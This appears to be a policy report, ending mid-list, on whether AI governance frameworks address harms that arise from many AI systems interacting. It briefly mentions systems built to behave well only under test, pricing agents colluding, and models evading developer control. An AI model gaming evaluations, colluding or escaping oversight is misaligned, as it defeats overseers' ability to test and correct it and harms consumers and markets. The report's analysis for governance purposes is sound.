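# Whether existing AI governance frameworks are sufficient for ecosystem-level harms

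## What an ecosystem-level harm is

An ecosystem-level harm is a harm that comes from the way many AI systems act on each other or depend on the same parts. The AI ecosystem is those systems, with their different owners, plus the people, models, tools and markets that connect them. AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and company policies meant to keep AI from doing damage. Most of these give someone a duty about a single thing. For example, a developer must test a model before releasing it, or a bank must keep a person in charge of a credit-scoring tool. An ecosystem-level harm can occur even when everyone has met every duty of this kind. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether such rules can deal with ecosystem-level harms, partly because they disagree about what counts as a single thing.

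### Models, systems and agents

The model, a trained AI network such as a large language model, is the smallest unit that rules commonly single out. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and data that make it usable for a task. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model inside it in early 2023. The boundary between the two is blurry. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from academic papers, laws and standards, and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model". Where the boundary is drawn can affect who is held responsible for harm. In a Chinese case the paper discusses, the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because components around the model had led it to produce the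 material.

A provider is an organisation that supplies an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that uses it, such as a hospital that buys a triage tool. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, gives the two different duties.

An agent is an AI system that works in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, doesn't count software without this loop as an agent, however clever its answers. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

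### From models to organisations

A framework's unit of analysis is the thing it examines and attaches duties to. For some years the usual unit was the model. This made sense because the computing power used to train a model predicted fairly well what it could do, and only a handful of companies could afford the largest training runs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how that reason weakened. SB 1047, a California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that did better when it used more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

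Attention had already begun to move from models to systems, since input filters, access controls and the computation allowed per question all change what a model can do in practice. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Brundage argues for widening the focus further, to whole companies. How well a model is protected against theft depends mostly on the company that holds it. And if a developer has built a system to behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines, more rigorous testing of the system won't reveal it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. They would have the rules triggered by a company's annual spending on AI research or computing, instead of by any property of a model.

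In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose keeping rules for models and adding other layers, including governance of agents and of cloud computing. They also describe "diffusion effects", which come from wide deployment and interaction between systems, and which nobody can predict by studying a model.

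Most of this widening still stops at a single organisation. Brundage mentions two higher levels, countries and the whole world, but leaves them for later. Companies appeal to Brundage as a target partly because each is a legal entity with a headquarters and a mailing address, which an ecosystem does not have.

### A test, and three cases

A single question separates ecosystem-level harms from the rest: would the harm remain possible if every component met its own standard?

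Safety engineers have asked for decades whether an accident came from a failed component or from the way components interacted. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, uses Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for an accident that arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. Leveson's examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight, and the Mars Polar Lander. In both cases the individual components behaved as their designers had planned, but their combined behaviour led to the loss of the craft. Leveson's remedy is better system engineering. A rocket has a system engineer who can apply it, but a market where the software of a thousand companies happens to interact does not.

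Take a biased hiring tool. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, describes one that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, a habit it had absorbed from past hiring decisions. If the tool met a standard that forbids sex discrimination, the harm would be gone, so this is not an ecosystem-level harm. Terren points out that such tools have discriminated while meeting technical standards, which is true and needs an answer. The answer is that those were poor standards. "Standard" in the test has to mean the best one that somebody could write for the component by itself, or every hole in the rulebook would count as an ecosystem problem. (Terren uses the word "ecosystem" differently, for the institution, incentives and oversight around one deployed tool.)

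Suppose a thousand firms buy the same accounting software, and a defect in it makes each of them overpay tax. The total loss may be enormous, but size alone does not make a harm ecosystem-level. This is a sum of individual harms, so it fails the test too. Each firm would have lost just as much if the other 999 had bought different software, and repairing the defect would fix the problem for all of them. The harm would be ecosystem-level if the fault were instead a rare error that any reasonable standard would allow, and it struck all thousand firms in the same hour, so that none could cover for another. Each firm's loss would then depend on how many others used the software.

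A market-wide sell-off qualifies as an ecosystem-level harm. Suppose several hundred investment funds each have an agent that holds the same bond and sells one block for every 2% the price falls within an hour, a rule any risk officer might approve. Suppose also that each sale lowers the price by 0.01%, ignoring outside buyers. With a hundred agents, a 2% dip leads to sales that lower the price by a further 1%, which is too little to trigger more selling. With three hundred, the sales lower it by a further 3%, which triggers every agent again, and the selling continues until someone halts trading or the agents run out of bonds. The tipping point is two hundred agents (2% divided by 0.01%). Every agent follows its rule throughout, and nobody could have found the tipping point by inspecting one of them. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted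 to each other and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* cites the crash as a precedent for AI incidents in which no single system is faulty.

The funds' rule and the standard for the hiring tool differ in what the rule-writer needs to know, even if both could be called too lax. A rule-writer can ban sex discrimination after looking only at the hiring tool, but the right selling rule for one fund depends on how many other funds hold the bond and what rules they follow. A regulator with that knowledge could still impose the duty fund by fund, much as financial supervisors consider the whole system when setting some requirements for single banks. So addressing a harm that passes the test requires somebody to look at the whole system, though the resulting duties may still fall on its parts.

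In a cascade, a failure passes from system to system and grows. Leveson counts cascades as component failures, since they begin with something breaking. Under the test used here, a cascade is an ecosystem-level harm if the initial error was small enough for the standard to allow it. Real standards always allow some errors, and a chain of systems can turn a tolerable one into a large loss.

Ecosystem-level harms are not unique to AI. For example, a traffic jam can form even when every driver obeys the law. Existing law can also apply to harms of this kind, and competition law and market rules exist largely to deal with them. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) add in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can turn out badly even when its parts behave well, and that bad behaviour in one part does not necessarily make the whole bad.

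Several recent papers describe this kind of harm from AI in general terms. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that a collection of safe agents is not safe by default, and *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would never spread misinformation individually but amplify a false belief by passing it around. These claims are about what can happen, and there is much less evidence about how often it does.

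### Neighbouring ideas

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) draws a distinction that is easy to confuse with this one, between individual, collective and societal harm. The paper illustrates all three with a biased facial recognition system. A person whom the system wrongly singles out because of skin colour suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone in the affected group. Societal harm is damage to something in which everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest: living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

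Smuha classifies harms by whose interest suffers, while the test above classifies them by how they come about, so the two classifications can differ. The facial recognition system causes societal harm, but the harm comes from one defective system, and a standard for that system could prevent it. A pensioner who loses savings in the sell-off suffers an individual harm with an ecosystem-level cause. Smuha's account of why societal harm goes unchallenged also applies to ecosystem-level harm. People may not know they have been harmed, or may find their own share of the damage too small to justify a lawsuit.

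*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Heidi Lund, a trade adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), is closer to the subject of this report. Lund describes the cumulative effects of lawful systems that rank, recommend and nudge, and calls them a blind spot of EU rules, which respond mainly to illegality or clear harm to an individual. Some of these effects would pass the test for an ecosystem-level harm. Others might come from one dominant platform acting alone, and a stricter duty on that platform could be enough to address them. Lund proposes fuller use of existing EU laws rather than new legislation.

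The term "systemic risk" causes the most confusion. It comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, as Darius and colleagues note. An ecosystem-level harm need not involve a collapse. For example, pricing agents could cause such a harm by keeping petrol a few cents too expensive for years. Conversely, a financial collapse may not be an ecosystem-level harm, because it can start with one very large bank that broke its own rules. The AI Act uses the term differently, for a class of advanced general-purpose models, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

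*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts each by where the harm first arose: in the AI system's output, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as markets and institutions. Harms that exist only in aggregate go into the last group, labelled systemic. Coders must assign each incident to a single group, so if a chain of failures begins with a wrong output that hurts one person, they record a fault in one system, however far the damage spreads. Counts made this way probably understate ecosystem-level harm.

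### How agents fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. With it, they failed in 31 of 40, although each followed a sound convention. Because the experimenters created the conflict deliberately, the result shows that miscoordination can happen this way, but not how common it is.

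*Conflict* is failure among agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in which some parties could do better without another doing worse. Overfishing and war are both conflict in this sense. Making each agent faithful to its principal does not help much, because the principals want different things.

*Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when pricing agents settle on high prices.

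Better AI should reduce miscoordination, since capable agents can talk to each other and agree on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Hammond and colleagues don't expect it to reduce conflict or collusion, which may get worse as agents become better at pursuing the goals they were given.

The three failure types do not cover every case. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can produce failures largely regardless of the agents' goals: private information, network effects, selection pressures, feedback between systems that adapt to each other, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that appear only in the group, and new openings for attackers. They classify the Flash Crash under network effects and destabilising feedback, and under none of the three failure types. In that sell-off, at least, the connections between the agents seem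 to matter more than their goals.

### Who governs the whole

How much anyone can do about such failures depends on who has authority over all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Known origin | An insurer's internal claims pipeline |
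| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | The shared framework | A marketplace with terms for all participants |
| Open | No one governs the whole | Verification, or none | Agents meeting strangers on the open internet |

The tiers show that the test depends on the unit of analysis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that an institution's agents, all running on one model, together exceed its risk tolerance even if each looks acceptable alone. This harm passes the test if the component is the agent, but fails if the component is the institution, because a duty to keep the agents' combined risk within tolerance would deal with it. Shifting the focus of governance from models to organisations therefore solves the part of the problem inside the singular tier, but does much less about agents that belong to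 different institutions.

Reid and colleagues also report that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare in industry in mid-2026. Companies mostly used agents for internal work that a person or a program could check, or put tightly restricted ones in front of customers. Where a customer service system contained several agents, one usually handed the query to another and stopped, so often only one was active at a time. Coding was the main exception, with one agent directing several others on parts of a task. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, including insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, and may not represent industry as a whole. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) similarly reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in its July survey let agents look things up but not carry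 anything out. Agents restricted in this way cannot place orders, so they cannot contribute to harms such as a sudden rush of orders.

Still, systems can affect each other without anyone having planned it. Reid and colleagues found that office agents working for different people may run into each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, so staff have them without having chosen to deploy one. Consumers' own agents have begun using company services designed for humans, without needing approval from a risk department. De Mooy reported in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (2026) that more than 2.8 million agents had joined Moltbook, a social network made for them, by late February 2026, although 93% of posts there drew no reply. Two firms whose agents never exchange a message may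 also rely on the same model from the same provider.

Deliberate connections between agents may not stay rare for long. Reid and colleagues expect that once firms use agents more widely, linking them across business functions will bring efficiency gains. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (November 2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on common protocols for their agents to communicate.

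## What existing frameworks require, and of whom

Several of the main AI frameworks mention interaction between AI systems, but they assign responsibilities to the maker or user of a single model or system, or to a single organisation. They also differ greatly in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding and carries fines, whereas the American government's risk management framework is voluntary.

### High-risk systems in the EU

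The AI Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Most of the Act's duties apply to the second level, high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including recruitment, education and the administration of justice. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after its release. Most other systems are subject to light transparency duties or none.

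As of December 2026, the high-risk duties are at least a year away. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for products. A main reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines and one finished standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", though Raposo's complaint is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding.

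Two of the Act's provisions for high-risk systems refer directly to interaction between AI systems. Providers must plan for foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines to include unintended uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how the system performs after release and, "where relevant", to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to other devices and software. The provider of a tool that sorts job applications would presumably have to study what happens when applicants' AI agents write and send the applications.

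Article 72 is probably the closest the Act comes to regulating an ecosystem, but its purpose is to check that the provider's own system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider works with data from its deployers and whatever other sources it can reach, but the article doesn't require other companies to show the provider what their systems did. It also covers only high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not securities trading, so the article would not cover the bond-selling agents in the earlier example, though financial law may.

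The Omnibus also strengthened duties to cooperate along the supply chain. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out that use. A supplier of a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Breaching these duties can now lead to a fine. The duties should help when a fault in a model causes a fault in a product built on it. But the owners of two agents that interact in a marketplace have no supplier relationship, so they owe each other nothing under these rules.

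Supervision is also divided by provider. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority over a system when the same corporate group built both it and its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products, some systems from financial institutions and a few other cases. The office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, which have further duties under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most of the rest. If a model developer's shopping agent and a start-up's agent running on the same model together distorted prices, the AI Office would supervise the first agent and a national authority the second. The two authorities must cooperate, but neither is tasked with supervising the interaction between the agents.

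The AI Office can open a formal investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a provider or deployer has broken the rules, but an ecosystem-level harm can occur without a breach. Article 82 of the Act partly addresses this by letting an authority order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. If several systems interacted harmfully, an authority could use this power on each in turn, but it would first have to work out the cause. It also could not use the power on systems outside the high-risk category.

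### Systemic risk under Article 3(65)

The Act has a second set of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built by other companies into their own products. All these providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test their models by attacking them and reduce the systemic risks they find. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces these extra duties. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

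How far the duties reach depends on what counts as a systemic risk. Article 3(65) sets three conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model into the products that companies build on it.

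High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar arithmetic steps). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in about twelve days. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

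Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the first condition is a mistake. Research on systemic risk in finance concentrates on how institutions affect each other, whereas the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single advanced models. A small model deep inside critical infrastructure could escape the systemic-risk label, while a huge model that hardly anyone uses would receive it. A model may also lose the label when better ones appear, because it is no longer among the "most advanced", even though just as many companies still rely on it.

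How much the condition excludes depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues read in three ways. On the first reading, the kind of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On the second, the level of risk must be much higher in the most advanced models, so help with biological weapons qualifies if those models give attackers much more help than older ones do. On the third and broadest, the risk only has to come from capabilities that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if lesser models have them too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails, partly because the AI Office's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as special to the most advanced models.

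That reading leaves out much ecosystem-level harm. The sell-off in the previous section needs only agents that can follow a one-line rule, so more advanced models would not make it much more likely. The sell-off also fits the third condition poorly. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread covered by the Act as vertical, from a model down into products, whereas the sell-off spreads sideways from fund to fund. Harm from shared reliance on one model fits the definition better because it travels down from a model. For discrimination, Hacker and colleagues argue that wide use can itself make the leading models riskier than others.

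They would remove the market condition because they worry that it neglects harms to dignity or democracy whose economic effect is hard to show. That objection matters less here because price collusion and sell-offs clearly affect the market.

The Act leaves some room for a broader approach. Recital 110 lists among systemic risks the effects of interaction and tool use, and an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting an entire city or field of activity. The Commission may also designate a model because its impact equals that of the most advanced ones, and under an annex to the Act it must consider how many users the model has. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study published by the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure this reach.

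But designation changes only which models the duties cover. The provider of a widely used model would still have to assess only risks that meet the definition in Article 3(65), and a recital can guide the reading of that article but cannot override it. Hacker and colleagues propose that lawmakers define systemic risk broadly, then use a separate threshold, such as training computation or company size, to decide whose models the duties cover. The Omnibus left both Article 3(65) and Article 51 unchanged.

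### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. At the *single-model* level, many organisations depend on one model, so its errors can appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the *multi-model* level, several models fail together, for example because they have similar training data or because many agents act in parallel. *Model-platform* risk arises when AI becomes part of a large platform that spreads or amplifies its output. Their main example is the chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. *Model-institution* risk arises when AI becomes part of policing, government or finance, as when a predictive policing system learns from biased records and sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods.

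These levels cover more than ecosystem-level harm. The Grok case was serious, but a good standard for the chatbot alone could have prevented it. The EU has since adopted one in the Omnibus, which has banned AI systems that can readily generate such images and lack reasonable safeguards since 2 December 2026. A predictive policing system that copies biased records is also mostly a single defective system. Component-level rules work least well at the first two levels. Article 3(65) covers part of the single-model level (the leading models that many companies use) and very little of the multi-model level.

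### The Code of Practice

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can choose to sign, explains how they can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories are presumed to comply with the Act, but the preamble to the Omnibus states that codes of practice grant no such presumption. To show how they comply, providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

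The Code names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public safety or fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this requirement will matter much in practice, because the Code concentrates so clearly on the four named risks.

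Some details of the Code come closer to addressing ecosystem-level harm than this criticism suggests. When providers look for sources of risk, the Code has them consider model tendencies that include collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems, the three failure types that Hammond and colleagues describe. Its list of possible safety measures includes techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

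Few official documents go this far, but the measures are only examples, and providers may choose among them. A communication protocol achieves little if only one company adopts it. The Code also does not require providers to test their models against each other's, which would be the obvious way to find out whether two models collude.

### Whether the Act covers agents

The AI Act does not define agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it is usually an AI system because it has some kind of interface, so the rules for both apply. An agent's autonomy and use of tools can also help the Commission decide whether to designate the model inside it. The Commission describes these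 views as preliminary and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety of agents.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, support the Commission on the main point. They find that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, and that lawmakers deliberately avoided naming particular designs so that they would not have to keep updating the law. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. A recruitment agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list, while an agent that writes code usually is not. They also find that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider worried about interactions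 would need much the same inventory.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more doubtful. They argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that provider and deployer have clearly separate roles. An agent that acts and adapts by itself makes all three less reliable. Many agents also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so most of its duties for systems do not apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues expect rules built around discrete models and systems to miss risks that come from deploying agents in real settings. However, the five problems they analyse in detail (performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight) can all arise with a single agent.

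The Commission seems right that the Act covers agents. Each agent in a market can be an AI system with a provider who is responsible for it. But the definitions apply to agents one by one, so anyone responsible for a single agent may not be responsible for what three hundred of them do together. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. The connection between two such agents is not itself a regulated object.

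### Voluntary frameworks: NIST, ISO and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as guidance for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI systems. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, identifies a system's context and possible harms, measures the risks, and acts on them, before and after deployment. Organisations take these steps only if they choose to or a customer insists.

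NIST comes close to naming ecosystem-level harm in its AI Risk Management Framework, which distinguishes harms to people, organisations and ecosystems. The last group includes harm to the global financial system and supply chains. A 2024 companion document on generative AI includes risks beyond any single system or organisation, such as monoculture, the repeated use of the same model. However, the suggested actions are for individual organisations. An employer concerned about monoculture might buy a less common hiring tool, but the framework gives it no way to learn how many competitors already use that tool.

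ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to individual organisations. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on individuals, groups and society, act on the results, and manage its relations with suppliers and customers. Outside auditors can certify that it does so. Two certified organisations may still run agents that interact harmfully, and neither auditor would have much reason to examine the other organisation's agents.

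Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and mainly concerns organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit in advance what an agent can access and do, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and help users to use it responsibly. It also treats interaction between agents as a risk and recommends testing agents together as well as separately. An organisation can do this with its own agents, the singular tier in Reid and colleagues' scheme, but would find this much harder with agents that belong to strangers.

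### American rules for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It imposes lighter duties than SB 1047, an earlier bill that failed. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

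The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. A sell-off could cause more than $1 billion in damage and still fall outside the definition, because ordinary selling is none of these acts. When a model causes harm in combination with other software, the risk counts only if the model contributed materially.

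New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it should have some experience of failures that spread between firms, but the duties it will enforce apply to each developer separately.

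The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. All these steps concern a company's own operations.

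### Monitoring after release

Many existing frameworks require or recommend monitoring after release, which is a point in their favor, especially for ecosystem-level harm. No test before release can show how a system will behave among other systems that do not exist yet, but monitoring can detect the effects once they begin. Article 73 of the AI Act also requires reporting of serious incidents.

What monitoring would reveal depends on who holds the data. In the sell-off, each of the three hundred funds would see the price falling and its own agent selling, but could not tell from its own records how many other agents followed the same rule. The frameworks described here do not require the funds to share what they know. Monitoring works better for harms that build up slowly, such as prices that stay a little too high for months, because someone has time to compare records.

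### Regulating the company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based regulation would impose duties on the few companies that spend the most on AI, whatever models they produce. This would close some gaps by covering models like o1-mini, which was too small for a computation threshold, and what a company does with its models before release. A regulator could also ask about the combined effect of everything the company runs, which examining each model separately would not reveal.

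Existing law already regulates AI partly by company rather than by model. California's revenue test selects companies, and the duty to report on internal use also focuses on the company. The Omnibus takes a small step in this direction by giving the AI Office authority over systems built on a model from the same corporate group.

Rules that apply to a whole company are attractive for addressing ecosystem-level harm mainly because a large developer can see activity across many customers. If hundreds of customers run their agents on its servers, it might notice that all the agents have started to sell the same bond. A company-wide rule could require the developer to watch for such patterns and act on them, which no rule for a single customer's agent could do.

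A developer still sees only its own customers' agents. Suppose that the three hundred bond-selling agents run on models from three developers, with a hundred agents each, and that it takes two hundred agents selling to set off another round of sales. Each developer honestly assesses its whole business and correctly finds that, after a 2% dip, sales by its own hundred agents would lower the price by only another 1%, too little to set off a second round. But together the agents lower the price by 3%, and the selling continues. The problem would be worse if some funds ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers, since no developer would see those agents.

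Lawmakers could lower the spending threshold to bring in more companies, but that would add separate assessments without combining them. The table gives each framework's status as of December 2026.

| Framework | Unit | Trigger | Main duty | Status | Interaction between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | AI system | Use in a listed area or a regulated product | Manage risks, document, monitor | Apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers analyse it "where relevant" |
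| AI Act, systemic-risk rules | General-purpose model | Over 10^25 operations (presumption), or designation | Test the model, reduce systemic risks | In force | A recital mentions interaction and chain reactions |
| EU Code of Practice | Model and its provider | Signature | Assess four named risks, look for others | Voluntary | Lists collusion, conflict and miscoordination as risk sources |
| NIST framework | AI system within an organisation | Own decision | Govern, map, measure, manage | Voluntary | Names harm to ecosystems |
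| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Own decision, often to gain a certificate | Run a management system for AI | Voluntary | Mainly suppliers and customers |
| California SB 53 | Developer and its frontier models | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents | In force | Harm with other software counts if the model contributed materially |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer and its frontier models | Close to California's | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Due to start 1 January 2027 | No separate duty |
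| White House accord | Company | Signature | Internal safety team, outside auditor | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 | None among the steps with deadlines |
| Singapore's agentic framework | Deploying organisation | Own decision | Limit agents, keep people accountable, test and monitor | Voluntary | Recommends testing agents together |

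## When many organisations rely on the same model

A monoculture arises when many organisations rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical plants. With AI, the worry is that many organisations will make the same mistake about the same person, or at the same time. This is easy to miss when rules call for assessing one model or one company at a time.

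Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and one good applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model to judge the same CV, they all make the same decision, so one good applicant in five is rejected by all ten.

A good applicant to ten employers gets two wrong rejections on average, whether the employers make independent errors or share a model. If the errors are independent, most good applicants get a few wrong rejections, but if the employers share a model, all ten reject the same fifth of good applicants. Each employer's audit shows a 20% error rate either way, so no employer can tell from its own records whether the others are making the same errors. A standard that allowed only 5% errors would reduce the harm, but a shared model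 would still shut out one good applicant in twenty.

### Why adding firms may not spread the risk

Sometimes the average of many decisions matters more than what happens to one person. Suppose *n* banks each estimate how often a certain kind of loan will default. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two banks have correlation *r*. The variance of the banks' average error is then:

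σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding banks shrinks only the part divided by *n*. With 100 banks and independent errors (*r* = 0), the variance of the average is 1% of a single bank's. With *r* = 0.3, it is 30.7%, and 1,000 banks would lower it only to 30.07%. By this measure, 100 banks with moderately correlated errors protect the system about as well as three with independent errors.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* applies the same idea to a fleet of AI agents. In its illustrative calculation, a single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover all but the worst 1% of financial losses. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, because one agent's good luck tends to offset another's bad luck. If all 256 share a base model, each needs $782, about five times as much as when they are independent.

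### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when firms accept correlated mistakes in exchange for greater accuracy, their decisions can be worse overall, even if nothing unusual happens.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its own ranking. A firm can use a human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With human evaluators, the second firm often gets its own evaluator's first choice, who may be a good candidate the other evaluator underrated.

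The result needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is better, on average, than the next one down.
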